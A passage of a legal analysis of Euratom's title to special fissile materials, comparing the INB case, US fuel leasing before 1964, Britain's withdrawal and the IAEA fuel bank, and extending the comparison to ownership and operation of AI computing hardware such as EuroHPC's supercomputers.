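INB tried to recover the uranium by arguing that the parties had broken the Euratom Treaty. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it claimed that the uranium had legally remained under the Community's control and ownership because INB had not asked the Commission for permission to export it. This was an odd argument, because it made Euratom the owner. But INB could benefit without being the owner. If the transfer to Nuexco was void, Nuexco had nothing to pledge, and INB could say that it was still entitled to the uranium.

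The higher regional court in Oldenburg needed to know what the Treaty required before it could decide this, so it referred eleven questions to the Court of Justice. The table lists the main ones, taken from eu.caselaw.bg, with the results of the judgment of 12 September 2006.

| What the Oldenburg court asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Does "processing, conversion or shaping" in Article 75 include enrichment? | Yes |
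| Does a foreign company become an undertaking under Article 196 by ordering enrichment in the Community or storing the product there? | No |
| Does Article 75 require the customer to get the same material back, and does it matter if the enrichment company takes title meanwhile? | Equivalent material is enough, and the change of title does not matter |
| Does a foreign company become an undertaking by buying or selling enriched uranium stored in the Community? | No |
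| Does Article 73 apply to contracts about uranium stored in the Community if all the parties are foreign? | No |
| Is enrichment "production" under Article 86, and is low-enriched uranium a source material? | No ruling |
| Can anyone acquire private title to the Community's materials, and what sort of right does Article 87 give? | No ruling |

The ruling on Article 73 damaged INB's argument most. That article requires the Commission's consent to certain agreements between a member state, person or undertaking on one side and a foreign party on the other. A contract between a Brazilian company and an American or Swiss one has foreign parties on both sides, so it did not need that consent, and INB could not invalidate its own contract for lack of it.

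Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro had reached the same result in his Opinion of 6 April 2006. He relied on Article 196 and concluded that the Brazilians fell outside the rules on consent. He also read the terms in Article 75 broadly, to include enrichment, because it is a technical process that changes the material's form or composition.

The Commission intervened in the case to argue that all enrichment contracts should go through the Supply Agency, according to Agence Europe's *Uranium enrichment contracts between EU companies and third countries not covered* (2006). The Court rejected this and required only that companies notify the Agency. As in the Lingen decision, the Commission seems to have focused on regulatory powers rather than the Community's title.

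### Question 9

The Oldenburg court's ninth question had two parts. The court first asked whether anyone can acquire and transfer title, as defined in section 903 of the German Civil Code, to materials that belong to the Community under Article 86. Section 903 lets the owner of a thing deal with it as he likes and exclude everyone else, within the limits of the law and other people's rights. The court also asked whether the right to use and consume under Article 87 exists as "a property or quasi-property interest sui generis", meaning a right of its own kind, alongside the rights listed in the Code.

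The question matters to banks because a German lender who takes movable goods as security normally has the borrower transfer ownership to it, while the borrower keeps and uses the goods. A utility cannot do this if private title to enriched uranium does not exist. It might instead transfer its Article 87 right, but that right belongs to whoever properly possesses the uranium, and the bank does not possess it. German law also does not let people create new kinds of property right by contract. A treaty can create one, so the Oldenburg judges asked whether Article 87 had done so.

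The Court did not address any of this in its five rulings, presumably because it no longer needed to. If INB's uranium came within the exception for foreign customers, the last paragraph of Article 75 expressly excluded it from Chapter 8, and the Community had never owned it. The coexistence of two titles would then have been a hypothetical problem. The case went back to Oldenburg as a dispute about contracts and German property law.

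The problem is real for fuel held by European utilities. The Court came close to it in 2015, when it held that Germany could tax the use of nuclear fuel that belonged to the Community. The judgment confirms that the holder's right is separate from ownership, but it does not classify that right or settle whether the fuel could be seized for the utility's debts.

### Ownership under public law

On the most literal view, the Community owns the materials outright, but under public law, so the ordinary rules on selling, pledging or losing goods don't apply. In the 1890s the German jurist Otto Mayer, borrowing from French law, had already argued that the state owns roads and rivers under a public form of ownership. In France, Maurice Hauriou defended a similar "administrative" ownership of the public domain.

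Most German lawyers rejected Mayer's idea, but Hamburg adopted it for its dykes in 1964, two years after a flood killed more than 300 people there. The city made the land under the dykes public property outside the Civil Code, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law in 1968. Private title to that land no longer exists, so no one can sell a strip of dyke to a neighbour.

The wording of Chapter 8 favours this view. Article 86 uses the ordinary word for property, and Article 91 leaves ownership to national law only for things that do not belong to the Community. On this reading, private title cannot exist in the same uranium.

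The French negotiators seem to have wanted title of this strength. CVCE's *Note sur la propriété des matières fissiles dans l'Euratom* (2006) reproduces a paper that the secretariat of the Euratom negotiating group wrote on 1 February 1957. According to the secretariat, supporters of Community ownership most often argued that the Americans and the British based their own systems of control on ownership. If Euratom did the same, the Americans might accept its inspectors in place of their own for the material they supplied. German socialists had also made Community ownership their condition for supporting Euratom, a position the secretariat called ideological.

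The secretariat thought perhaps the strongest argument for Community ownership of the materials was that it would remain the legal source of the Community's control however the technology changed. The Treaty's system of control fitted the technology of the day, and technical progress could make it useless and force governments to negotiate again.

The secretariat gave the French delegation some credit for this argument, because Community ownership would complicate France's own plans for nuclear weapons. An exploding bomb would destroy the Community's property, so someone would have to compensate the Community. The final text of Article 86 avoided this problem by limiting the Community's title to material under safeguards.

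Article 87 is the hardest provision to reconcile with full ownership because it gives the holder an "unlimited" right to use the material. A defender of the theory can answer that public owners often open their property to others, as a state does with its roads. But a state can still close a road, charge a toll or ban lorries, and the Community, as owner, has no similar power over its uranium.

### An empty title

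The Community's ownership under Article 86 may be ownership in name only. This follows from James Penner's argument that property is essentially a right to exclude others, because the Community cannot keep a utility away from its own fuel rods, though Penner was not writing about nuclear fuel. The Community also earns nothing from the fuel and bears none of the risk of falling prices. The financial account that was supposed to give the title some economic meaning has never existed, and according to the Commission, its absence caused no difficulties.

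That is a strong case, but it conflicts with Article 2(f), which lists exercising the right of ownership among the Community's tasks. It would be strange to give the Community the task of exercising a right with no content, and courts try to avoid reading treaty provisions as pointless. The member states could also have dropped the ownership chapter when they negotiated the Lisbon Treaty. Instead, as Grunwald notes, they declared in the preamble to a protocol that the Euratom Treaty's provisions must continue to have "full legal effect". This is limited evidence, because governments may well have copied out the preamble without considering the ownership chapter.

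A better objection to calling Euratom's title empty is that it has some minor effects. A tax on the mere ownership of stored fuel might fail even though Germany's tax on its use survived, and a utility that returned fuel could claim its value under Article 89. The weaker claim that the title is nearly empty would be hard to refute.

### A power to regulate under the name of ownership

Governments sometimes call something their property when they mean that they intend to regulate it. The French jurist Jean-Baptiste-Victor Proudhon argued in 1833 that the state does not own the public domain as a person owns a house, but looks after it for everyone's use. In 1922 the American legal scholar Roscoe Pound made a similar argument about the claim that American states owned the wild game within their borders. He thought the states had the power to govern hunting, but did not own game the way they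 owned office furniture. The US Supreme Court called state ownership of wildlife a legal fiction in 1948 and abandoned the theory in 1979.

Mathijsen came close to this position when he argued that the Community's property rights end where its power to control ends. The main evidence is the condition in Article 86, under which the Community's title lapses when material leaves safeguards for a defence programme. Ordinary owners do not lose title because an inspector loses the right to visit, but the condition makes sense if the Community's title exists to support supervision.

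Article 89 does not fit the view that Euratom's ownership is only a regulatory power. A regulator does not credit companies with the value of the goods it regulates, or owe them money when it takes possession of those goods. The drafters evidently thought Euratom's ownership took something from the holder that had to be recorded in the accounts.

Treating "property" as only another name for the powers in Chapters 6 and 7 would also make Chapter 8 redundant.

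### A right of its own kind

The Oldenburg judges suggested that Article 87 might create a right unknown to the Civil Code. The Community's title can be seen the same way, as the other half of a pair of rights that exists only in the Euratom Treaty. The holder's right under Article 87 matches neither a lease nor any form of usufruct in the national codes, and the Community keeps its title through every change of holder. Fitting these rights into German or French categories would give the same uranium a different status in each country, so it makes sense for a Community-wide treaty to have its own categories.

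This theory explains all the articles because it was designed to fit them, but it predicts very little. For example, calling Euratom's title "a right of its own kind" doesn't settle whether a bank can take enriched uranium as security until somebody specifies what the right includes. Mathijsen did take a position on one point. He thought the Community could hold title to leased material that a foreign company also owned, which is a partial yes to the Oldenburg court's question.

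His answer is hard to reconcile with Article 91, which divides things into those that belong to the Community and those whose ownership national law determines. Enriched uranium under safeguards is in the first group, so there seems to be no room for a second owner under national law. One could reply that Article 91 settles ownership only in relation to the Community, and that companies can still be owners in relation to each other. Unlike German law, English law allows something like this, because its courts usually ask which of two parties has the better title without looking for an absolute owner.

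Of these theories, the regulatory one probably best explains why Article 86 exists, and public ownership probably best explains its wording. The word "property" alone has never decided a case for the Community, so a practising lawyer would be wise to assume that the title has only the effects that specific provisions give it, such as the exemption from direct taxes and the credit for returned fuel.

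### Deleting Chapter 8

Another way to find out what the legal title does is to imagine removing only the ownership provisions, Articles 86 to 91, and keeping the Treaty's chapters on supplies and safeguards. The result would be very different from abolishing the whole Treaty. Wolf's *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration* opens with two German quotations, one demanding abolition and the other imagining the Treaty gone "for a logical second". The second writer concludes that the common legal discipline on nuclear power would disappear and leave the anti-nuclear member states to fend for themselves, which may be right about the Treaty as a whole.

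According to CVCE, the secretariat found in 1957 that the draft Treaty already allowed the Community to sell fissile materials or lease them out. The negotiators could therefore establish Community ownership by adding one article, and at first sight ownership would change how institutions applied the Treaty much more than what it said.

| Matter | With Chapter 8 | Without Chapter 8 |
|---|---|---|
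| Owner of enriched uranium and plutonium | The Community | Whoever national law recognises |
| Right to burn the fuel | The holder, under Article 87 | The owner or its lessee, under national law |
| Supply contracts | The Agency must sign | The same |
| Right of option on new production | The Agency acquires a right of use | The Agency acquires ownership, as with natural uranium |
| Exports | Through the Agency, with the Commission's authorisation | The same |
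| Inspections, sanctions and deposit of surplus material | The Commission's powers under Chapter 7 | The same |
| Loss if the price falls | The holder | The owner, normally the same company |
| Returning unused fuel for its value | The holder can probably claim it | No claim |
| Pledging fuel to a bank | Uncertain | Ordinary national rules |
| Tax on the ownership of stored fuel | The Community might claim immunity | No immunity |
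| Suing abroad to recover stolen material | The Community can try, as owner | The company or state that owns the material has to sue |
| Waste before it is ready for disposal | The Community owns any special fissile material in it | National law decides |

Nothing in this table would change what a reactor operator routinely does. The operator would still declare its fuel, admit the inspectors and send its supply contracts to Luxembourg. But its bank would be better off, because the bank could take fuel as security without worrying about the ninth question.

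Without ownership, the Community would lose most in unusual situations, such as a lawsuit abroad over stolen uranium. A company whose material the Commission withdrew as a punishment would have a better claim to compensation. The Community's case for a seat in international negotiations would be a little weaker, though the safeguards chapter would probably still be enough to support the 1978 ruling.

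Deletion would also remove the insurance against technical change that the secretariat described in February 1957, though the Commission has not needed it in the seven decades since. Benn cited the safeguards regulation of 1976, which the Council had approved. The Commission replaced that regulation in 2005 and again in 2025, each time under Chapter 7. Centrifuges have displaced gaseous diffusion, the enrichment method the negotiators knew, but uranium enriched by centrifuge is still special fissile material because the definition does not mention the method.

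Ownership was also a weaker fallback than the secretariat supposed, because the drafters then limited the Community's title to materials "subject to the safeguards provided for in Chapter 7". Any future material or process that fell outside that chapter would also fall outside the Community's ownership. The Community therefore cannot rely on title for control where supervision fails, except perhaps over stolen material that inspectors cannot reach.

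Some officials at the time may have thought that the Commission would have enough power even without ownership. The Wilson Center's *Note on the Control System and the Powers of the Commission* (1957) summarises a paper of 20 January 1957, which concluded that the Commission's powers would be large enough to ensure effective control. However, that paper also covered ownership and exports, so those powers may have included ownership.

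If Article 86 were deleted, ownership of the enriched uranium and plutonium would depend on whether private title already exists beneath the Community's, which the Court has never decided. If it does, each utility would remain the owner of its fuel. Otherwise, the material would have no owner until a legislature named one. Any government that wanted to end the Community's title would therefore first have to write a rule on who owns the material, as the British had to when they left Euratom.

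## American fuel before 1964, British fuel after 2020 and the IAEA fuel bank

When the Six argued about Community ownership in 1957, its supporters pointed to the United States, where the government owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium. In 1964 Congress ended compulsory government ownership but kept the controls. The Community similarly lost its title to the material in Britain at the end of 2020. Reactors in both countries kept running after the title ended, so these cases are better evidence of what title does than imagining the Treaty without Chapter 8. In Kazakhstan, by contrast, the IAEA bought uranium in order to own it.

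### How the American government leased its fuel

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that also produced the material for American nuclear weapons. One aim of the Act was government control of the "production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946). The AEC owned all such material in the country by operation of law, much as the Community later would.

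The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence, but not to own the fuel. The United States kept title to all the special nuclear material (the American term for enriched uranium, uranium-233 and plutonium) that a licensed reactor used or produced, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints American statutes. Utilities therefore leased their fuel from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

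A utility paid an annual use charge, which in the early 1960s was 4.75 per cent of the fuel's value. It also paid for the uranium it burned, and the AEC paid it a set price for the plutonium it produced. Suppose a utility leased fuel worth $20 million for three years, then returned uranium worth $14 million and plutonium worth $2 million. If the charge applied to the full starting value, the utility would pay $2.85 million for use and $6 million for the uranium it burned, and receive $2 million for the plutonium. Its net cost would be $6.85 million.

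The American arrangement before 1964 was much closer to a car lease than anything in the Euratom Treaty is. The Atomic Energy Commission supplied the fuel, collected rent and got back whatever was left, none of which the Community does.

The rent also gave the AEC a way to influence the industry. The text of the law on GovInfo, the federal government's publishing service, shows that the AEC had to charge commercial reactors for leased material but could choose whether to charge for research. At the time it licensed every power reactor as a research project, because it had not yet found that any type was ready for commercial use. It could therefore waive the rent, and in 1955 it offered to do so for seven years for companies that built demonstration reactors. This allowed the AEC to subsidise the industry by forgoing income, without needing money to hand out.

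### Why the government gave up ownership

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) proposed the change, sending a bill to Congress in March 1963. President Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act on 26 August 1964. The *Annual Report to Congress of the Atomic Energy Commission for 1964* (1965) presents the act as part of an effort to make atomic energy less of a government monopoly. It describes the main long-term effect as financial, because continued leasing might have tied up three or four billion dollars of government money in utilities' fuel by 1980. For comparison, the AEC's net cost of operations in fiscal year 1964 was $2.7 billion.

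Ownership was expensive for the American government because it had to provide the fuel and recovered its value only slowly. The Community has never had to pay to acquire or keep title, which may be the main reason its title has lasted so much longer than the American one.

American utilities lost a cheap source of finance. The AEC estimated that buying fuel would add 0.2 to 0.4 mills (tenths of a cent) to the cost of a kilowatt-hour at most reactors. The Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, which the AEC approved for construction in December 1964, had a planned capacity of 515 megawatts. At 80 per cent of capacity, it would have generated about 3.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so buying fuel would have added between $0.7 million and $1.4 million to its annual costs. The AEC expected competition and its new enrichment service to offset the increase in the 1970s.

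Congress spread the change over nine years.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 26 August 1964 | Private companies could own special nuclear material |
| 1 January 1969 | The AEC could start enriching privately owned uranium for a fee |
| 31 December 1970 | The AEC's guarantee to buy plutonium from domestic reactors ended, and after this date it could supply new power-reactor fuel only by selling it or enriching a customer's uranium |
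| 30 June 1973 | Utilities had to have bought their leased fuel or returned it |

The Act extinguished title that the government held solely because of the 1954 ownership rule, but not title it had gained through another lawful transaction, according to the clause reprinted by CustomsMobile. The AEC had made the leased uranium in its own plants, so it presumably remained the owner until a utility bought the material or gave it back. Congress thus distinguished between owning something because you made or bought it and owning it only because a law declares you the owner. The Community owns a utility's fuel only because a law declares it the owner.

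### What licensing still controls

Private companies still needed a licence to possess special nuclear material after 1964. The AEC continued to control it for health, safety and national security, and exports still required an agreement between the United States and the country concerned.

The government also kept the power to take the material back. The 1964 Act removed the title condition from the list of licence terms but kept another, which makes every licence subject to the government's right to recapture the material in a war or national emergency. Under a separate section of the 1954 Act, the regulator can retake the material when it revokes a licence. In cases of extreme importance to security or public safety, it can do so before the revocation procedure ends. Since 1964 these powers have applied to fuel that utilities own outright, so the government does not need title to seize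 fuel.

The American evidence has a weakness, because some of the control that seemed to come from licensing might have come from the AEC's monopoly on uranium enrichment. The AEC was the country's only enricher in 1964 and for years afterwards. A utility that defied it would have had no other domestic supplier of fuel, whoever owned the fuel already in its reactor.

The monopoly has also ended, though. The government privatised its enrichment business in 1998, and the European company Urenco has operated a plant in New Mexico since 2010. Both businesses needed licences, and the rules on possession and recapture still apply. In 1964 the government lost only the rent and the ability to waive it.

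### Negotiating over the fuel in Britain

Britain left the European Union and Euratom on 31 January 2020, but a transition period kept most of the old rules in force until 11 p.m. on 31 December. The Community's title and its safeguards both ended at that moment.

The two sides had published papers on both subjects on 13 July 2017. The European Commission's *Position paper on nuclear materials and safeguard equipment (Euratom)* (2017) followed an earlier version that the Commission had sent to the other 27 member states in June. According to World Nuclear News' *UK government charts legal route out of Euratom*, the British paper proposed that title should pass to whoever had the right to use and consume the material, whether they were in Britain, the Union or elsewhere. It also proposed that contracts the Supply Agency and the Commission had already approved should stay valid without further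 approval.

Tom Greatrex, the head of Britain's Nuclear Industry Association, complained that the European Commission's position paper contained "very little detail". He said settling who owned the material was critical, but only the first of several problems, according to PoliticsHome's *NIA comment on European Commission position paper on nuclear materials* (2017).

Waste caused more public argument than title did. After reports that Britain might return radioactive waste to the countries it came from, the British energy ministry told the Financial Times that the talks would concern "legal ownership not physical location", according to India Environment Portal's *UK threatens to return radioactive waste to EU without nuclear deal*. The owner and Britain would then agree, on commercial terms, what happened to the material. Britain also wanted spent fuel and waste to remain the responsibility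 of the country that generated them. The UK government's *Technical note on Spent Fuel and Radioactive Waste* based this position on the 2011 waste directive rather than on Article 86, so the duty to deal with the waste did not depend on who owned it.

### How Article 83 transferred title

The final terms are in Article 83 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020). At the end of the transition period, special fissile materials in Britain stopped being Community property and became the property of the persons or undertakings that had the unlimited right of use and consumption under Article 87 of the Euratom Treaty.

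Under Article 83, the materials "shall become the property" of the holders, which suggests that the negotiators did not think the holders already had private title beneath the Community's. The American Congress, by contrast, had only needed to extinguish the government's title. Cautious drafters might have used the same words to remove doubt, and Article 83 is not a court ruling, but it is some evidence against the idea that two owners can share the same uranium.

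Nuclear companies had been using the word "ownership" more loosely. In January 2017 the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2017) reported that the United Kingdom had taken "ownership" of some Spanish and German plutonium. The Community still had legal title to it, so Britain can only have taken over the right to use and consume it, along with any duties in the contracts. After 2020 the word's everyday and legal meanings were the same.

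Article 83 gives no tonnages, but Britain had about 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium at the time, nearly all at Sellafield. About a sixth of it was held for foreign customers, mostly Japanese utilities. Article 83 transferred title only to material that the Community had owned until then. It also covered the enriched uranium in power stations and fuel factories, and the special fissile material in spent fuel.

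### Material in Britain that belongs to companies in the Union

Article 83 has extra rules for material in Britain whose holder is a member state, or a person or company established in one. Suppose a German utility had plutonium at Sellafield at the end of 2020. The utility became the owner, but the Community can still require it to deposit the plutonium with the Supply Agency or in another store that the Commission can supervise. The Community also has the right to conclude any contract to supply the plutonium to a buyer in Britain or outside the Union. Exports to a third country need authorisation from the German authorities, and some of the Community's old rules on notifying exports also apply.

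A last clause gives the Community "any other rights arising under the Euratom Treaty from ownership". The word "other" implies that the rights listed earlier, to order a deposit and to conclude contracts, also arise from ownership, which counts against the view that the Community's powers do not come from its title.

But the Agency has the same exclusive right to contract for natural uranium, which the Community does not own. A likelier explanation is that the Treaty was about to stop applying in Britain, so the negotiators had to write down the powers the Community wanted to keep, and added a general clause in case they had missed something. Whichever reading is right, the Community now has an owner's rights over this material without owning it, so those rights do not depend on title.

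The Community would have to enforce them indirectly, since its inspectors no longer have a right to enter Sellafield. It could put pressure on the German utility, which is still subject to Community law at home. If the utility brought its plutonium back to Germany, the Community would presumably become the owner again under Article 86 without any sale, because the utility would have imported the plutonium.

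### What changed for British operators

British companies could own their fuel outright after 2020, and could pledge or sell it under ordinary property law. They also no longer needed the Supply Agency's signature on a contract with a supplier in Britain or Canada, because they had left the Treaty's supply system, not because title had transferred.

Leaving Euratom's safeguards caused far more work. The Office for Nuclear Regulation needed new legal powers to take over the Commission's inspection role, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom discusses implications of its departure from Euratom treaty* (2017). Britain signed a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which took effect when the transition period ended, and planned new nuclear cooperation agreements with Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States. Industry had warned of a "cliff edge" that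 could disrupt the whole fuel cycle. Foreign suppliers might have stopped deliveries if Britain had lacked a recognised inspectorate.

The Community never had title to natural uranium, so none passed in 2020. But British companies holding it still got new inspectors and reporting rules, just like companies holding enriched uranium. Those changes must therefore have come from leaving Euratom safeguards. For enriched uranium, the transfer of title added little that an operator would notice day to day.

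Negotiators also had to settle who would own the Commission's safeguards equipment in Britain. The British government considered buying it at a fair price. This question was arguably more pressing than who owned the fuel, because British inspectors needed equipment from their first day, whereas a reactor runs the same way whoever owns its fuel.

The British case cannot show what effect title would have in a crisis, because Britain had already promised to keep a strict safeguards regime and no operator tried to exploit the changeover. Plutonium is also expensive to store and few reactors can use it, so the case does not show whether the Community would have tried harder to keep its title to more valuable material.

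### The IAEA's own uranium in Kazakhstan

The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, for countries whose fuel supply breaks down and who cannot find a replacement. In 2023 it held 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023). That is roughly enough to fill the core of one large power reactor.

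The IAEA bought this uranium and has title to it. Kazakhstan provides the warehouse and the company that runs it. Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed a host agreement in August 2015, which took effect on 31 January 2017. Its French text, the IAEA's *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017), places the uranium under the IAEA's control and in its legal possession, although the cylinders are on the Kazakh company's premises. The company may store the uranium but not use it.

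The agreement protects the owner in detail:

- Kazakhstan may not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate the uranium, whether by court order, executive decision or new legislation.
- Nobody may enter the store without the Director General's consent, except for regulatory inspections, the operator's own duties and emergencies. The operator must record each of these visits and report it.
- IAEA staff have access at any time, and the IAEA may fit its own locks and seals.
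- Kazakhstan may not obstruct the movement of the uranium, and the IAEA is exempt from export bans. It must give 90 days' notice of what it will export and 30 days' notice of the route.
- Kazakhstan pays for storage, electricity and staff. The IAEA pays one euro a year towards storage.

The IAEA's rights as owner are limited. Kazakh law applies unless the agreement provides otherwise, and Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and security. The IAEA needs the government's consent to sell or lend the uranium inside Kazakhstan. The agreement renews automatically every ten years unless one side objects at least a year before the term ends.

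Most of these protections would be possible without title. The immunity from seizure covers things the IAEA holds or administers as well as things it owns, so the IAEA could have claimed immunity for borrowed uranium. Title does help against outsiders. If the company that sold the uranium went bankrupt, its creditors would have no claim on the cylinders, but a lender's creditors might.

### Who decides on release

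In December 2010 the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, set the conditions for releasing uranium from the bank. The Arms Control Association (2015) lists four. The fuel supply to a power plant must have been disrupted, and the state must be unable to obtain fuel on the market or from another government. The state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and be complying with it. It must also have signed a supply agreement with the IAEA and paid the full cost of replacing the uranium. The Director General then decides whether to release it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, some governments that the IAEA has criticised, such as Iran's, may not regard the Director General as neutral.

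Title gives the IAEA the right to refuse requests for its own fuel, but it can also refuse requests for fuel from a reserve it doesn't own. Russia set up a store of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, run by the state company Rosatom, to supply the IAEA for its members. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the store was full by December 2010. The IAEA's Director General also decides on releases from that store, under criteria fixed in advance.

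After the decision, Russia would still have to keep its promise to supply uranium that it holds. In Kazakhstan the IAEA already owns the uranium and only has to collect it. An owner therefore depends less on the host's goodwill, which is probably the strongest practical argument for title in any of the three cases.

Owning the uranium does not guarantee that the IAEA can transport it. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the cylinders have to cross another country to reach most customers. The IAEA's board approved a transit agreement with Russia along with the host agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*. If Russia closed its railways, the IAEA would still own the uranium but would need another route.

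No country appears to have drawn on the fuel bank since the IAEA's board approved it. At the time, John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, said that nobody had explained how a country that kept its commitments might lose its fuel supply and then get fuel from the same governments through the IAEA (World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*). The bank's rules show how an international owner can reserve control on paper, but nobody knows whether Kazakhstan and Russia would let the uranium through during a serious dispute.

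### The cases compared with Euratom

| | Euratom | United States before 1964 | Britain since 2021 | IAEA bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | The Community, by operation of law | The federal government, by operation of law and often as producer | Initially whoever had the right of use at the end of 2020; buyers since | The IAEA, by purchase |
| Custody | The holder | The licensed company that leased the fuel | The operator, sometimes on behalf of another owner | A Kazakh company, with legal possession in the IAEA |
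| Allocation | Companies negotiate and the Supply Agency signs | The AEC supplies licensed users | Owners by contract, within licensing rules; the Community keeps rights over Union holders' material | The Director General, under the board's criteria |
| Inspection | The Commission and the IAEA | The AEC | The Office for Nuclear Regulation and the IAEA | The IAEA, with Kazakh regulators for safety |
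| Remedy | Sanctions up to withdrawal of the material | Revoking the licence and retaking the material | Enforcement by the regulator, or a property claim by the owner | Arbitration; Kazakhstan pays to move the bank abroad if its breach ends the agreement |

The IAEA owns the uranium in the fuel bank, but its right to inspect that uranium does not come from ownership. The host agreement relies on Kazakhstan's ordinary safeguards agreement, which the IAEA also uses to inspect Kazakhstan's own uranium. That agreement has been in force since 1995, more than twenty years before the bank opened.

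Allocation follows title more closely. The AEC and the IAEA could decide who received material because they had it to give and had not promised anyone an unlimited right to use it. The Community has title but neither of these advantages, so it has to rely on the Supply Agency's signature.

Remedies depend more on who governs the place where the material is than on who owns it. The American government could retake fuel because it had marshals and courts in the same country as the reactors. If Kazakhstan kept the cylinders, the IAEA would have to take the dispute to three arbitrators, and the President of the International Court of Justice would choose any arbitrator the parties failed to appoint. An award in the IAEA's favour would confirm that it owned the uranium, but Kazakh officials would still have to release it.

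## Owners of computers who do not run them

The IAEA owns the uranium in its fuel bank in Kazakhstan, and a local company runs the storage site. AI computers often have separate owners and operators too. A financing company may own the chips and a landlord may own the building, while an AI developer decides what the chips compute. In the European Union, a Union body owns supercomputers that national research centres operate.

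### Chips, buildings, hours and models

Developers train and run AI models on accelerators, processors that do many simple calculations in parallel. In law an accelerator is a movable object, like a lorry, so its owner can sell it, lease it or pledge it to a bank. It is of little use on its own. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 system combines 72 accelerators, weighs more than a tonne and draws about 120 kilowatts, so it needs a building with a large electricity supply and liquid cooling.

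That building often belongs to someone else. A landlord can decline to renew the lease, and may be able to cut the power if the tenant stops paying, but it has no access to the computers and no reason to know what they are doing.

Customers who rent computing power buy hours of machine time. In law, such an hour is a claim against whoever runs the machine, and nobody can store it. If a chip sits idle for an hour, that hour of work is lost, whereas uranium left in a cylinder is still there the next year. The IAEA's fuel bank therefore has no exact counterpart in computing. An institution that wanted a reserve of computing power would have to keep machines idle or contract for the right to displace other users.

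The trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in about two minutes. It is unclear how far copyright protects weights, because a computer calculates them and no human writes them. Developers rely mostly on secrecy and contracts with the people who have access.

### What the work leaves behind

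A reactor uses up its fuel, and Euratom's inspectors can check the loss in grams. Training models for a year does not use up an accelerator, so an inspector who counted the chips in a data centre in January and again in December would get the same number whether they had been used to forecast the weather or to design a weapon.

The electricity meter shows that the chips were busy but little about what they were doing. The operator's records, such as job lists, traffic between machines and stored files, are better evidence. They are easy to delete, though, and an operator with something to hide would presumably delete them.

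Fuel is also harder to repurpose than a chip. Power-station uranium needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas a chip's user can load different software in minutes. An owner who wanted to control how its chips were used would therefore have to monitor them continuously, while an owner of fuel could rely on occasional measurements.

The owner of a computer is better off than the Community in one respect, because the owner gets the chips back when a lease ends. By then the chips will have lost most of their value, mainly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Companies usually write chips off over five or six years.

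The owner of a computer has a weaker claim to what it produces than the Community has to plutonium. The Community acquires title to plutonium as it forms in a reactor, but owning a computer does not by itself give anyone title to a model that somebody else trained on it. Any claim to the model has to come from a contract or a statute, and the big cloud companies' standard terms leave customers' content with the customers.

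### Supercomputers that belong to EuroHPC

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is a Union body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers with money from the Union budget and national governments. It is probably the closest existing thing to pooled compute. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) sets out its founding rules, which the Council of the European Union has amended twice for AI. *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) added "AI factories", which combine supercomputers designed for training AI models with support services for their users. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) added much larger "AI gigafactories", which private consortia will mostly pay for.

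| Type of machine | Owner | Union's contribution | Union's share of machine time | When title can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end or AI-optimised | EuroHPC | Up to 50 per cent of purchase and running costs | Up to 50 per cent | From five years after the acceptance test |
| Quantum | EuroHPC | Up to 50 per cent of purchase and running costs | Up to 50 per cent | From four years after the acceptance test |
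| Industrial-grade | EuroHPC, alone or with private companies | Up to 35 per cent of the purchase cost | Up to 35 per cent | From four years after the acceptance test |
| Mid-range | EuroHPC and the participating governments' purchasing bodies | Up to 35 per cent of purchase and running costs | Up to 35 per cent | Once the machine has fully depreciated |
| AI gigafactory | A consortium; EuroHPC may own the part the Union paid for | Up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment | In proportion to its contribution | After at least five years of operation |

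EuroHPC does not run any of these machines. Article 9 requires it to entrust the operation of its supercomputers to a "hosting entity" in a member state, usually a national computing centre. Before the purchase begins, the two sign a hosting agreement that covers liability, quality of service, the accounting of machine time and the terms on which title may pass. For example, EuroHPC will own the Dutch AI supercomputer it put out to tender in March 2026, and the foundation Stichting NLAIF, whose members include the research organisation TNO, will manage it (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

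The Union's share of machine time depends on its share of the cost, not on who holds title, and the host's government or governments get the rest. EuroHPC owns all of a high-end machine but distributes at most half of its hours.

EuroHPC's title is also temporary. After five years the Governing Board, on which the Union and the participating states sit, may transfer a high-end machine to the host, sell it to someone else or scrap it. A host that takes title pays EuroHPC the machine's remaining value. If a computer that cost €300 million is worth €30 million at the transfer, the host pays €30 million and the public bodies that financed the purchase lose the other €270 million. Under the Euratom Treaty, by contrast, the holder bears such losses.

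### JUPITER

The largest EuroHPC machine is JUPITER, which opened in September 2025 at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. It has about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators and was the first computer in Europe to reach an exaflop, a billion billion calculations a second. Buying and running it for six years costs about €500 million. EuroHPC pays half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia share the other half.

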